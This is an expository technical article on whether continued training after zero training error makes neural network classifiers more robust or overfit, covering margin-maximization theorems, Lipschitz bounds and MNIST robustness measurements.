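# Does Training Past Perfect Accuracy Make Neural Networks More Robust or Overfit Them?

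## What training still changes after every training example is classified correctly

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image, computes a score for each possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's weights, which may number in the millions. Training adjusts these weights to fit a set of labelled examples, usually by gradient descent. Each step of gradient descent calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter the loss, a measure of how poorly the scores fit the given labels, and then moves all the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through the training examples is an epoch. Large networks often have enough weights to reach perfect training accuracy, meaning that they classify every training example correctly, and practitioners commonly keep training them after that. Researchers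 disagree about whether the additional epochs make a network more robust, meaning harder to fool with small changes to its inputs, or make it overfit, meaning that it improves on the training examples at the expense of new ones.

In one experiment, training past perfect accuracy made a network more robust but slightly less accurate on new images. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, trained a small four-layer image network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. After 38 epochs, it correctly labelled every training image and 99.3% of the unseen test images. When they continued training to epoch 10,000, training accuracy stayed at 100% and test accuracy fell to 99.1%, or roughly twenty more errors on 10,000 images. But it generally took a larger change to an image to make the network mislabel it, for both training and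 test images.

### Training error and training loss

The weights kept moving after epoch 38, when training accuracy could no longer rise, because gradient descent follows the slope of the training loss. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020) distinguish training loss from training error in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* Training error is the average over the training set of a penalty that is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so it equals one minus training accuracy. Training loss is the average of a smooth substitute for that penalty. Gradient descent needs the substitute because a tiny change to the weights almost never flips a label, so the slope of the training error is zero nearly everywhere and gives no direction to move in.

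Training usually minimizes the cross-entropy loss instead of the classification error. With two labels, +1 and −1, a network can output a single number whose sign is the predicted label. Multiplying that number by the true label gives the output margin m, which is positive exactly when the prediction is right. The loss on the example is log(1 + exp(−m)), and its gradient with respect to m is −1/(1 + exp(m)).

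| Output margin m | Loss | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

All three rows describe an example the network already classifies correctly. At a margin of 10, the gradient is almost 6,000 times weaker than at a margin of 1, which is why learning slows so much, but it is still above zero and keeps increasing the margin. No finite margin brings the loss to zero. The squared loss, by contrast, reaches its minimum as soon as the score equals its target. The table also implies that late training depends mostly on the examples with the smallest margins, because the others contribute little to the gradient.

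In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) defined the terminal phase of training as the period after the first epoch with zero training error. In practice, they started it at 99.9% training accuracy (99.6% for ImageNet, a large photo dataset) because wrong labels in several standard datasets can keep a network from fitting every example.

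With more than two labels, the output margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. The cross-entropy loss is still log(1 + exp(−m)) if m is instead the correct label's score minus the log of the summed exponentials of the other scores. The two versions of m differ by at most the log of the number of wrong labels, about 2.2 for ten digits, so the table is still a fair guide.

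Rounding can make the computed gradient exactly zero. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) traces this to the sum 1 + exp(−m), where m is the margin. Standard code rounds the sum to exactly 1 once m passes about 5.5 in the 16-bit format bf16, 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic or 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic. Beyond that limit, the computed gradient on the correct label's score is zero, while the gradients on the other scores are still positive. These limits matter for very long runs, because a loss of 10^−20 on a single example requires a margin of about 46, and the average loss in the MNIST experiment had fallen to about 10^−882 by the last epoch. Lyu and Li reached such values only by rewriting the loss computation and raising the step size as the loss fell, so an ordinary training script would not have reduced the loss as far in the same number of epochs.

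### Scale and direction of the weights

Once a network classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent can still lower the loss by scaling up all the weights by the same factor or by changing their relative sizes. In many networks, only changing the relative sizes moves the decision boundary, the set of inputs where two labels tie.

A linear classifier's loss can fall without its decision boundary moving. Suppose the weights are w = (3, 4) and an input's score is its dot product with w, so the boundary is the line through the origin perpendicular to w. The input x = (1, 1) has a score of 3 + 4 = 7. Its distance to the boundary is the score divided by the length of w, which is 5, so the distance is 7/5 = 1.4. Multiplying w by 10 raises the score to 70 and the length of w to 50, so the distance is still 1.4. If the label of x is +1, the logistic loss on x falls from about 0.0009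 to about 4 × 10^−31, but the classifier gives every input the same label as before.

Something similar holds for homogeneous networks, a large class of deep networks. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c to the power L. Lyu and Li note that fully connected and convolutional networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, are homogeneous if they have no bias terms (the constants that each layer adds). They also note that L is then the number of layers. For example, doubling every weight in such a network with four layers multiplies all its scores by 16 and doesn't change its predictions.

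A falling training loss is poor evidence that anything useful is happening, because growth in the scale of the weights is enough to lower it. For linear classifiers, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the length of the weight vector grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, while its direction slowly approaches the one with the largest margin.

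*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) studied small tasks such as addition modulo 113, on which networks often memorize the training set early and start to get new cases right only much later, a delay known as grokking. After the networks reached 100% training accuracy, their updates pointed largely in the direction that merely scales up the scores. When the researchers removed this component from the gradient, the networks generalized quickly. In these tasks, then, late training mostly increased the scale of the scores, which delayed the changes that improve generalization. The balance between the two kinds of change may well be different in networks trained on photographs, since that task is very different from modular arithmetic.

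### Margins, adversarial examples and robustness

Scaling up the weights increases the output margin without moving the decision boundary, so comparing an early network with a late one requires a measure that scaling doesn't change. The normalized margin is the smallest output margin on the training set divided by the length of the weight vector raised to the power L. For a linear classifier, L is 1 and the normalized margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point.

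Suppose the training set in the example above has a second point with the label +1, at (−1, 2). With w = (3, 4), its score is 5 and its distance from the boundary is 1, so the normalized margin is 1. If the weights turn to the direction of (1, 2), both points are about 1.34 from the boundary. The normalized margin has increased by about a third, although the first point is now slightly closer to the boundary. The normalized margin measures only the distance of the training example closest to the boundary, so it can increase while other examples move closer to it.

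In a deep network, the normalized margin is no longer a distance. Lyu and Li used a variant that divides by the product of the layers' lengths, and in their network it rose from 0.0000565 at epoch 38 to 0.00118 at epoch 10,000. Neither number measures how much an image must change before the network misclassifies it.

That amount matters because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a network mislabel them. To a person, an altered image may look the same as the original. The attack works because the attacker chooses the direction of the change. With the weights (3, 4), the point (1, 1) can move any distance at right angles to the weights and keep its label, but it loses its label once it moves 1.4 straight towards the boundary. An image with hundreds or thousands of pixels can change in a great many directions, so random noise of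 a given size moves it very little along the most harmful one.

The L2 robustness of a network at an input is the Euclidean distance from that input to the nearest input that the network misclassifies, or zero if it misclassifies the original. Robust accuracy at a perturbation size ε is the share of examples that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation up to that size. Both misclassified examples and correctly classified ones that such a perturbation can flip lower this share, so a network can gain robust accuracy at a large ε while losing plain accuracy, as happened on MNIST. Many experiments instead limit the change to each pixel, often to 8/255 of the pixel range, and networks may rank differently under the two limits.

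Researchers can rarely compute these distances exactly for a deep network, so they run an attack, an algorithm that searches near an input for one that the network gets wrong. The true distance is no larger than the distance to any misclassified input the attack finds. If the attack finds none, a better algorithm still might, so robust accuracy measured by attacks is an upper estimate of the true value.

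### Three senses of overfitting

A network overfits when its performance on new data worsens while its performance on the training data improves. "Overfitting" is ambiguous because "performance" can mean test loss, test accuracy or robust accuracy.

Overfitting is often easiest to see in the test loss. Ishida and colleagues describe an early stage in which the training and test losses both fall but the training loss falls faster, and a later stage in which the test loss rises. Test accuracy can still improve while the test loss rises. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 100 and 4,000, the loss on held-out images rose from 0.55 to 1.18 while the error fell from 10.4% to 8.9%. Stopping the run early because of the rising loss would have produced a less accurate classifier.

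Overfitting in robust accuracy is best known from adversarial training, in which the network trains on inputs that an attack has perturbed. *S2O* (2026) describes this as widely considered one of the most effective defences. Its characteristic failure is called robust overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows this failure on CIFAR-10, where robust performance on test images peaks at some epoch and then gradually worsens while the robust error on training images keeps falling.

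By these definitions, the MNIST network overfitted slightly in test accuracy but not in robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy on test images is almost the same at epochs 38 and 10,000 for small perturbations, and clearly higher at epoch 10,000 for larger ones.

### The argument from longer training to robustness

The reasoning that leads from more epochs to a safer network has four premises:

1. Longer training enlarges the normalized margin.
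2. A larger normalized margin means that the training points lie farther from the decision boundary.
3. The added distance carries over to new data.
4. The network does not lose accuracy on new data along the way.

Lyu and Li proved a version of the claim about the margin for homogeneous networks. *Position* (2026), an essay on machine-learning research, predicts that in more complex models the normalized margin of the features in the second-to-last layer keeps increasing after the training error reaches zero. The step from margin to distance is exact for a linear classifier. For a deep network it depends on the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can multiply a change in its input, and this constant may also grow during training. The claim about the margin and the step from margin to distance both concern only the training set. Lyu and Li observed in their experiment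 that new images benefit too, but they did not derive this result.

Classical statistics gives a reason to expect that continued training will reduce accuracy on new data. Training sets contain noise, such as wrong labels and accidental features of particular images, and a model with more parameters than training examples can fit the noise along with the pattern. According to Papyan and colleagues' summary of the standard argument, noise then causes disproportionate changes in the fitted parameters. The cross-entropy loss seems to make this worse, because the examples with the smallest margins dominate late training and a mislabelled image is likely to be one of them. The traditional remedy is early stopping, which ends training, or goes back to an earlier version of the network, when performance on held-out data stops improving.

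As networks grow past the size at which they can fit the whole training set, their test error often falls a second time, a pattern called double descent. Ishida and colleagues take this as support for training to zero error, but they point out that it doesn't settle whether to push the loss to zero as well, and they think one should not. Their method, flooding, replaces the loss J with |J − b| + b for a small positive number b, so that gradient descent becomes gradient ascent whenever the loss drops below b. They report better test performance with it. Papyan and colleagues let the loss fall freely in 21 pairings of datasets and networks, and in 18 of them test accuracy was higher at the last epoch than at the start of the terminal phase. The two findings are compatible, because flooding stops the loss from shrinking toward zero but still allows many epochs of training at perfect training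 accuracy.

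## How continued training enlarges the normalized margin

The first premise in the argument that longer training improves robustness is that it enlarges the normalized margin. For linear classifiers, a complete proof of this also shows how fast the margin grows. The proofs for deep networks are weaker and don't cover many commonly used networks. In experiments, the margin keeps growing, but very slowly with ordinary training settings.

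### Linear classifiers

Soudry and colleagues analysed gradient descent with a small fixed step size on data that some linear classifier can label without error. They proved that after t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + r(t).

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example an output margin of at least 1, and r(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost every dataset. The vector ŵ points in the direction with the largest normalized margin, because the larger a direction's normalized margin, the shorter a vector in that direction can be while still giving every example an output margin of at least 1. The first term grows without limit while r(t) stays bounded, so the direction of the weights approaches the max-margin direction from any starting point.

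This happens because an example's pull on the weights shrinks almost exponentially as its output margin grows, so the examples with the smallest margins dominate late training. In the earlier example, the points (1, 1) and (−1, 2) both have the label +1. With w = (3, 4), their output margins are 7 and 5, so the second point pulls about seven times as hard as the first. If the weights grow tenfold, the margins become 70 and 50, and the second point pulls almost 500 million times as hard. Practically the whole gradient then points towards (−1, 2), and following it turns the weights towards that point, which raises its margin relative to that of (1, 1).

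The weights stop turning at the direction of (1, 2), where both points lie about 1.34 from the boundary. In this example ŵ is (1/3, 2/3), which equals 4/9 of (1, 1) plus 1/9 of (−1, 2). Late in training, the two points contribute to the gradient in the same four-to-one ratio, so gradient steps lengthen the weights without turning them. If the dataset had other points farther from the boundary, their share of the gradient would shrink to zero.

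This process is extremely slow. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9 and that of 1,000,000 is 13.8, so the length of the weights only about doubles between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000. For the two points above and a step size of 1, the formula gives the following values.

| Steps | Length of w | Total training loss | Distance from the boundary to the nearest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0 | 5.6 × 10^−4 | 1.288 |
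| 1,000,000 | 11.1 | 5.6 × 10^−7 | 1.315 |
| 10^12 | 21.4 | 5.6 × 10^−13 | 1.328 |
| Limit | infinite | 0 | 1.342 |

Squaring the number of steps only halves the gap to the largest margin. Progress is slow because the remainder r(t) keeps the tip of the weight vector about 0.62 away from the line through (1, 2), and the angle to that line shrinks only because the vector gets longer. In general, the loss falls like 1/t, while the gap shrinks like 1/log t. Soudry and colleagues conclude that the margin may still be improving noticeably when the training loss is already tiny.

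The limit depends on the optimizer. Adding momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, made no qualitative difference in their simulations, but switching to Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight separately, did. On a small dataset with one coordinate stretched by a factor of 20, gradient descent approached the max-margin direction. Adam classified every training point correctly, but its weights still didn't point in that direction after two million epochs.

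A bias term also changes the limit slightly. The usual way to add one is to give every input an extra coordinate equal to 1. Gradient descent then finds the largest margin in the extended space, which is generally not the largest margin in the original one.

Their theorem covers deep networks only when training changes a single layer and each ReLU unit eventually stops switching between zero and nonzero output. Still, the convolutional network they trained on CIFAR-10 behaved much as the linear theory predicts. The norm of its last layer's weights rose roughly logarithmically, from 16.5 at epoch 100 to 27.5 at epoch 4,000, while the training loss fell from 0.03 to 0.00003.

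### The theorem for homogeneous networks

Lyu and Li removed the restriction to a single layer. Besides homogeneity of order L, they assume that the loss has an exponential tail, as cross-entropy does, and that at some point in training it is low enough to guarantee perfect training accuracy. If the loss J is the sum of exp(−q) over the N training examples, where q is an example's output margin, the threshold is J < 1. Every term is then below 1, so every output margin is positive. For the logistic and cross-entropy losses, the threshold is log 2.

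Their cleanest result concerns gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Even there the normalized margin can dip for a short time, so they follow a smoothed margin instead:

smoothed margin = log(1/J) / ρ^L,

where ρ is the length of the weight vector. The normalized margin has the smallest output margin, q_min, in place of log(1/J). The two are close because the largest of the N terms in J is exp(−q_min), and therefore

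exp(−q_min) ≤ J ≤ N exp(−q_min),

q_min − log N ≤ log(1/J) ≤ q_min.

Dividing the second line by ρ^L shows that the smoothed margin never exceeds the normalized margin and is smaller by at most log N / ρ^L. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, log N is about 11. Since ρ grows without limit, the difference approaches zero.

Lyu and Li proved that the smoothed margin never decreases once the loss is below the threshold. The proof splits the motion of the weights into a radial part, which lengthens the weight vector, and a tangential part, which turns it. Homogeneity determines the radial part. Lengthening the weights by a small percentage raises every output margin by L times that percentage, and from this it follows that

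½ d(ρ²)/dt = L × (sum of q exp(−q)) ≥ L J log(1/J).

Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights, which is the squared radial speed plus the squared tangential speed. Combining this with the bound on the radial part gives

d/dt log(smoothed margin) ≥ L × (tangential speed)² / (½ d(ρ²)/dt).

The right-hand side is never negative. Radial motion alone raises log(1/J) by at least as large a percentage as ρ^L, so it can't reduce the smoothed margin. Tangential motion lowers the loss without increasing the norm of the weights, so it raises the smoothed margin. The smoothed margin therefore rises whenever the weights change direction, which they must do for the decision boundary to move.

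### Where the weights end up

The smoothed margin can't exceed the largest possible normalized margin, so it converges. Lyu and Li showed that any direction the weights approach in the long run is the direction of a KKT point of the problem of finding the shortest weight vector that gives every training example an output margin of at least 1. The KKT (Karush-Kuhn-Tucker) conditions are the first-order conditions for a solution. Here they require the weight vector to be a sum, with non-negative coefficients, of the gradients of the output margins of the examples whose margin is exactly 1. In the linear example, the vector (1/3, 2/3) has this form, with coefficients 4/9 and 1/9.

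Gradient descent maximizes the margin for linear classifiers, where every KKT point is the max-margin solution, but this is only loosely true of deep networks. A deep network's output margins are complicated functions of its weights, so a direction can satisfy the first-order conditions while a quite different direction has a much larger margin. Lyu and Li note that it is easy to construct cases in which gradient descent ends below the global maximum.

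Lyu and Li left open whether the direction of the weights converges, and they constructed a smooth homogeneous function for which it circles forever. In 2020, Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky proved that the direction does converge for gradient flow on homogeneous networks built from standard components, as Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recount in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*.

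Lyu and Li also found that the length ρ of the weights grows like (log t)^(1/L) and the loss falls like 1/(t (log t)^(2 − 2/L)). With L = 1, these are the rates for linear classifiers. In a network with four layers, going from step 1,000 to step 1,000,000 doubles log t, which increases the length of the weights by only about 19%.

These results do not establish how much the normalized margin will grow in a practical run. The theorem guarantees no minimum total gain, and a network that is already close to a KKT point with a small margin may gain almost nothing. Lyu and Li show that training passes an approximate KKT point after a finite time, but such a point need not have a large margin.

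### Random batches, large steps and biases

Gradient flow differs from ordinary training, which takes steps of finite size and uses a random batch of examples for each. Lyu and Li extended their theorem to finite steps, but only for networks whose output is a smooth function of the weights, which excludes ReLU networks.

*The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (Schechtman and Schreuder, 2025) closed part of this gap. It covers networks with two labels and ReLU-type activations, trained with random batches and a constant step size. In this analysis, the direction of the weights moves in small, noisy steps toward a larger normalized margin. As the loss falls, the gradients shrink and the weight norm grows, so each step changes the direction less and the noise averages out, even though the step size is fixed. The normalized margin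 converges to a positive limit, the direction approaches the same set of KKT points, and ρ^L grows like the logarithm of the number of steps.

Schechtman and Schreuder make the stronger assumption that the normalized margin stays above a positive constant from some step onward, whereas Lyu and Li derive this from a single moment of low loss. With random batches, a step that lowers the loss on one batch may push an example outside that batch back across the boundary. Proofs that this eventually stops happening exist only for restrictive settings. Schechtman and Schreuder's result also doesn't show that the margin increases from one step to the next.

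Large step sizes often make the training loss oscillate at first, while the older theory assumes that it falls at every step. Cai, Wu and colleagues proved in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Two-Layer Networks* that the oscillation ends once the loss drops below a threshold, which is lower for larger steps. Below a second, lower threshold, the normalized margin increases almost monotonically. They studied two-layer networks with smooth activations, training only the first layer. In experiments on 6,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes and cars, the margin grew as predicted after the oscillation ended, regardless of the step size.

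Most practical networks aren't exactly homogeneous. In a two-layer ReLU network with biases, for example, doubling every parameter quadruples every part of the output except the final bias, which only doubles. Cai, Zhou and colleagues call a network near-homogeneous of order M if such discrepancies grow more slowly than the M-th power of the weight length. They subtract a correction for the discrepancies from log(1/J) in the smoothed margin and prove that the corrected margin increases. The loss and the weight length follow the same rates as before, and under an extra smoothness condition the weight direction converges to a KKT point of the homogeneous network that remains when the weights become very large.

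This covers biases, residual connections (which add a block's input to its output) and common smooth activations such as GELU and SiLU. The loss must first fall below a threshold, which is lower when the correction is larger. For finite steps, the network must also be twice differentiable in its weights, which again excludes ReLU.

The guarantee also weakens with depth. The relative gap between the corrected margin and the true normalized margin shrinks at a rate of at least (log t)^(−1/M), and M is 50 for ResNet-50, a widely used image network. After 10^13 steps, that factor is still about 0.93, so no real training run of a network this deep will come near the limit the theorem describes.

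The theory doesn't cover networks with normalization layers or softmax attention. A normalization layer rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size, so making the preceding weights larger doesn't make its output larger, and the network is no longer near-homogeneous. The theory therefore excludes the standard ResNet, which uses batch normalization, and the transformers behind current language models.

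### How fast the margin grew on MNIST

Lyu and Li measured the growth of the normalized margin in two versions of their four-layer image network, one with biases in every layer and one with biases only in the first layer, which keeps the network homogeneous in its weights. With a constant step size of 0.01, both versions reached perfect training accuracy after about 100 epochs. Their margins kept rising, but only to about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs.

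When the researchers raised the step size as the loss fell, the networks reached perfect training accuracy after about 20 epochs. The margin reached about 0.0012 by epoch 10,000, more than six times its value at a constant step size. In the homogeneous version, the margin reached 0.00013 by epoch 107 and 0.00046 by epoch 935, so within 1,000 epochs it was larger than the margin after 10,000 epochs at a constant step size. The margin also grew in a larger network on CIFAR-10, with and without biases, which suggests that the growth is not limited to homogeneous networks.

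The output margins grew partly because the weights changed direction and partly because they became larger. Between epochs 38 and 10,000, the average training loss fell from about 10^−10 to about 10^−882. Bounds like those relating J to q_min imply that the smallest output margin grew by a factor of roughly 80 to 170. The normalized margin grew by a factor of 21, so the larger weights account for only a factor of about 4 to 8.

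The varying step size compensates for the vanishing gradient. The safe step size is inversely proportional to the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes. After perfect accuracy, the curvature shrinks roughly in proportion to the loss, so the safe step size grows as the loss falls. Lyu and Li therefore set the step size to α divided by the average loss of the previous epoch. If an epoch lowers the loss, α increases by about 15%; otherwise, α decreases by about 7% and the epoch runs again. α stayed between 10^−9 and 1, so the actual step size was at least 10^870 near the end of training.

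Ordinary computer arithmetic can't represent such numbers, since the smallest positive number in the 64-bit format is about 5 × 10^−324. Lyu and Li stored the logarithm of the previous epoch's loss and computed only the ratio of the current loss to the previous one, which stays near 1. A step of size α on this ratio has the same effect as the enormous step on the original loss. They computed the network's scores in 32 bits and converted them to 64 bits for the loss. When every margin in a batch exceeded 30, they replaced log(1 + x) with x, which is almost exact when x is that small.

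A standard 32-bit training script stalls much earlier than Lyu and Li's run, in which the smallest output margin ended above 2,000. Once the output margin passes about 16.6, rounding removes the gradient on the correct label's score. Prieto and colleagues call this failure softmax collapse, after the function that turns scores into probabilities by taking exponentials. On their small arithmetic tasks, computing the softmax in 64 bits postponed the collapse and let test performance improve further.

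They also proposed StableMax, which replaces the exponentials with a function that grows more slowly, and the networks then generalized without regularization. But StableMax also removes the exponential tail that the margin-maximization theorems assume. Mor Shpigel Nacson and others later found that, for linear classifiers, losses with polynomial tails do not lead to the max-margin direction, as Soudry and colleagues report. Better generalization under StableMax is therefore not evidence that the margin reached its maximum.

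### Faster methods

Even without rounding errors, a constant step size is a slow way to reach a large margin. *Achieving Margin Maximization Exponentially Fast via Progressive Norm Rescaling* (Wang, Min and Wu, 2023) compares several methods on linearly separable data. With a constant step size, the gap to the largest margin shrinks like 1/log t. Normalized gradient descent divides each gradient by the current loss, much as Lyu and Li's schedule does, and the gap then shrinks like 1/t. The norm of the weights grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the weights stay at a roughly constant distance from the max-margin line, as in the two-point example. Near that path, the part of the gradient that pulls them towards the line almost vanishes.

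Their method gets around this by multiplying all the weights by a number greater than 1. Rescaling doesn't change the classifier or its margin, but it moves the weights farther from the max-margin line, to where the pull towards the line is stronger. The method then takes a few normalized gradient steps to improve the direction, and repeats the cycle. Under mild conditions on the data, the gap shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

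The theory covers only linear classifiers on separable data. Wang and colleagues also report consistent improvements in test performance for deep networks, but this doesn't establish that the normalized margin grew at the same rate. Their results do show that the number of epochs is a poor measure of progress towards a large margin, because on the same data a few hundred steps of one method can produce a larger margin than a trillion steps of another.

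### Weight decay

These theorems all assume that nothing stops the weights from growing. In practice, many people use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. With plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding λ/2 times the squared length of the weights to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the decay. This combined loss has its minimum at finite weights, and the training loss no longer approaches zero.

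Soudry and colleagues point out that for a fixed positive λ the minimum is generally not a max-margin solution. At finite weights, the direction still depends partly on points farther from the boundary, not only on the nearest ones. For the two points in the example, the minimum with λ = 0.01 has a normalized margin of about 1.27, less than gradient descent without weight decay reaches in 1,000 steps. With λ = 0.0001 it is about 1.30, still below the maximum of 1.34.

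As λ approaches zero, the minimum of the penalized loss approaches the max-margin direction. Saharon Rosset and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers in 2004, and Lyu and Li cite a 2019 proof by Colin Wei and others for homogeneous networks. The 2019 result guarantees the largest margin, not just a KKT point, but it applies only to the global minimum, which gradient descent may fail to find in a deep network. In the linear case, gradient descent does find the minimum, so with a fixed weight decay, extra epochs stop changing the margin once the weights settle. Its final value depends on λ rather than on the length of training.

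## When a larger normalized margin means a more distant decision boundary

The theorems about gradient descent concern the normalized margin, but robustness depends on how far an attacker must move an input to cross the decision boundary. For a deep network, the normalized margin gives only a lower bound on this distance, and the bound also depends on how steeply the network's scores change with the input. This steepness changes during training, so the normalized margin can grow while the decision boundary stays where it is.

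### From margin to distance

Take a homogeneous network with two labels and divide its weights by their length, which doesn't change its predictions. The output margin of an example x is then that example's normalized margin, γ(x), and the normalized margin of the training set is the smallest of these values. Let β be the Lipschitz constant of the network with the normalized weights. Moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most βd. To reach a misclassified input, the margin has to fall from γ(x) to zero or below, so βd must be at least γ(x). As Lyu and Li point out, it follows that

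L2 robustness at x ≥ γ(x) / β.

The scale of the weights does not affect this bound, because removing the normalization multiplies the margin and the Lipschitz constant by the same factor. For a linear classifier, β is 1 and an attacker who moves straight towards the boundary lowers the margin as fast as the Lipschitz constant allows, so the bound is exact.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that, with more than two labels, the guaranteed minimum distance to the decision boundary is the margin divided by the product of √2 and the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores. The √2 appears because a perturbation can lower the leading score and raise the runner-up at the same time. If the two highest scores are 7 and 4 and the Lipschitz constant is 1, no perturbation shorter than 3/√2, or about 2.1, can change the label. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) used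 this relationship in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* to certify large networks, meaning to prove that no perturbation below a given size changes the prediction.

For fully connected ReLU networks with two labels, β is at most 1. Each layer stretches distances by at most its spectral norm (the largest singular value of its weight matrix), which never exceeds the length of the layer's weights, and ReLU doesn't stretch distances. The normalized margin is therefore a guaranteed minimum distance to the decision boundary, so a larger normalized margin guarantees a larger minimum distance.

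The guaranteed distance is usually far too small to matter. The MNIST network is convolutional and applies the same weights at many positions in the image, so β can exceed 1. With Lyu and Li's layer-by-layer normalization, the two filter sizes (5 × 5 and 3 × 3) and the factor √2 limit β to about 21. The final normalized margin of 0.00118 then guarantees a distance of about 0.00006 on images whose pixels range from 0 to 1. Changing one pixel by one grey level (1/255) moves the image about 70 times as far. The true distances are much larger, but the bound can't show whether they grew.

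### Why the guarantee can be far from the true distance

The Lipschitz constant describes the steepest change anywhere in the input space, but the path from an example to the boundary may be much less steep. Brau and colleagues note that, with two labels, the bound equals the true distance only if the score changes at the maximum rate all the way to the boundary. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows that the guarantee is tight if we know only the network's Lipschitz property. A better estimate requires more information about how the network's output changes near the example.

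The Lipschitz constant is also NP-hard to compute exactly, so researchers often multiply the constants of the individual layers to get an upper limit. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) compared this limit with the steepest change they found at actual training images. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the limit was about 40 orders of magnitude larger. The method doesn't work for transformers, because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs.

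The steepness at the training examples may be a better guide. Khromov and Singh trained a network to 100% training accuracy on a small problem with three classes of points in a plane. The maximum steepness was 136 at the training points and 144 over a million points spread across the whole region, while the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants was 389. The network was steepest near the decision boundary, where steepness matters most for an attack.

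They also tracked the Lipschitz constant during training. On MNIST1D, a dataset of short one-dimensional signals, the steepest change at the training examples grew 63-fold from the start of training in a network with 256 units per hidden layer and 40-fold in one with 65,536. The weights were not normalized, so growth in their scale may account for much of the increase. The experiment shows that the Lipschitz constant does not stay fixed during training, but not whether it grew faster than the margins.

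### A margin that grows while the boundary stays put

A network with two weights shows how the margin and the distance can come apart. Let f(x) = a·ReLU(bx), where a and b are positive, and train it on a single point, x = 1, with the label +1. The output margin at this point is ab. Under gradient flow,

da/dt = g b and db/dt = g a,

where g is the size of the loss gradient with respect to the margin. Both a² and b² therefore grow at the rate 2gab, and a² − b² never changes. The network is homogeneous of order 2, so its normalized margin is ab/(a² + b²).

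Starting from a = 1 and b = 3, both weights grow while a² − b² stays at −8, so they become nearly equal and the normalized margin rises from 0.3 towards 0.5. For positive x, the normalized network outputs x times ab/(a² + b²), so its Lipschitz constant equals its normalized margin. The output is positive for every positive x and zero for all other inputs, so the boundary is always at 0. With the logistic loss, training passes through the following values.

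| a | b | Training loss | Normalized margin | Lipschitz constant | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.46 | 0.00098 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 1 |
| 4 | 4.90 | 3 × 10^−9 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 1 |
| 10 | 10.39 | 7 × 10^−46 | 0.4996 | 0.4996 | 1 |

The normalized margin increases by two thirds because the weights of the two layers become closer to equal. Any two positive weights with the same product compute the same function, but the weight vector is shortest when they are equal. The normalized margin therefore rises when a network produces the same scores on every input with a shorter weight vector.

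Dividing by the product of the layers' lengths, as Lyu and Li did on MNIST, removes the effect in this example, since ab divided by ab is always 1, but it doesn't remove it in general. With a second hidden unit, the output is a₁·ReLU(b₁x) + a₂·ReLU(b₂x). If training starts at a = (3, 1) and b = (1, 3), the output margin is 6 and the product of the layers' lengths is 10, so the normalized margin is 0.6. Gradient flow then turns the vectors a and b towards each other, and the normalized margin approaches 1 while the boundary again stays at 0.

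In these networks the boundary can't move, however the weights change. In a larger network, training may both move the boundary and let the network represent a given function with smaller weights. Either change can raise the normalized margin, so finding out how much each contributed requires measuring distances to the boundary.

### Distances measured on MNIST

Lyu and Li measured robustness at five checkpoints from the MNIST run with the rising step size, using the network with biases only in the first layer. They saved the network when the training loss first fell below 10^−10, 10^−15, 10^−20 and 10^−120, and at epoch 10,000. All five checkpoints had 100% training accuracy.

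| Epoch | Training loss | Normalized margin | Relative to epoch 38 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10^−10 | 0.0000565 | 1 | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10^−15 | 0.0000950 | 1.7 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10^−20 | 0.000130 | 2.3 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10^−120 | 0.000461 | 8.2 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10^−882 | 0.00118 | 21 | 99.1% |

They estimated the distance from each image to the boundary with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the predicted label. The attack minimizes the squared length of the perturbation plus a penalty that applies while the correct label still has the highest score, and it tries several weights for the penalty.

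On the training images, robust accuracy at sizes below about 0.3 rose from each checkpoint to the next. At larger sizes, it rose until epoch 935. The final checkpoint was clearly better than the first, but in some ranges it was little or no better than the checkpoints from epochs 75 to 935.

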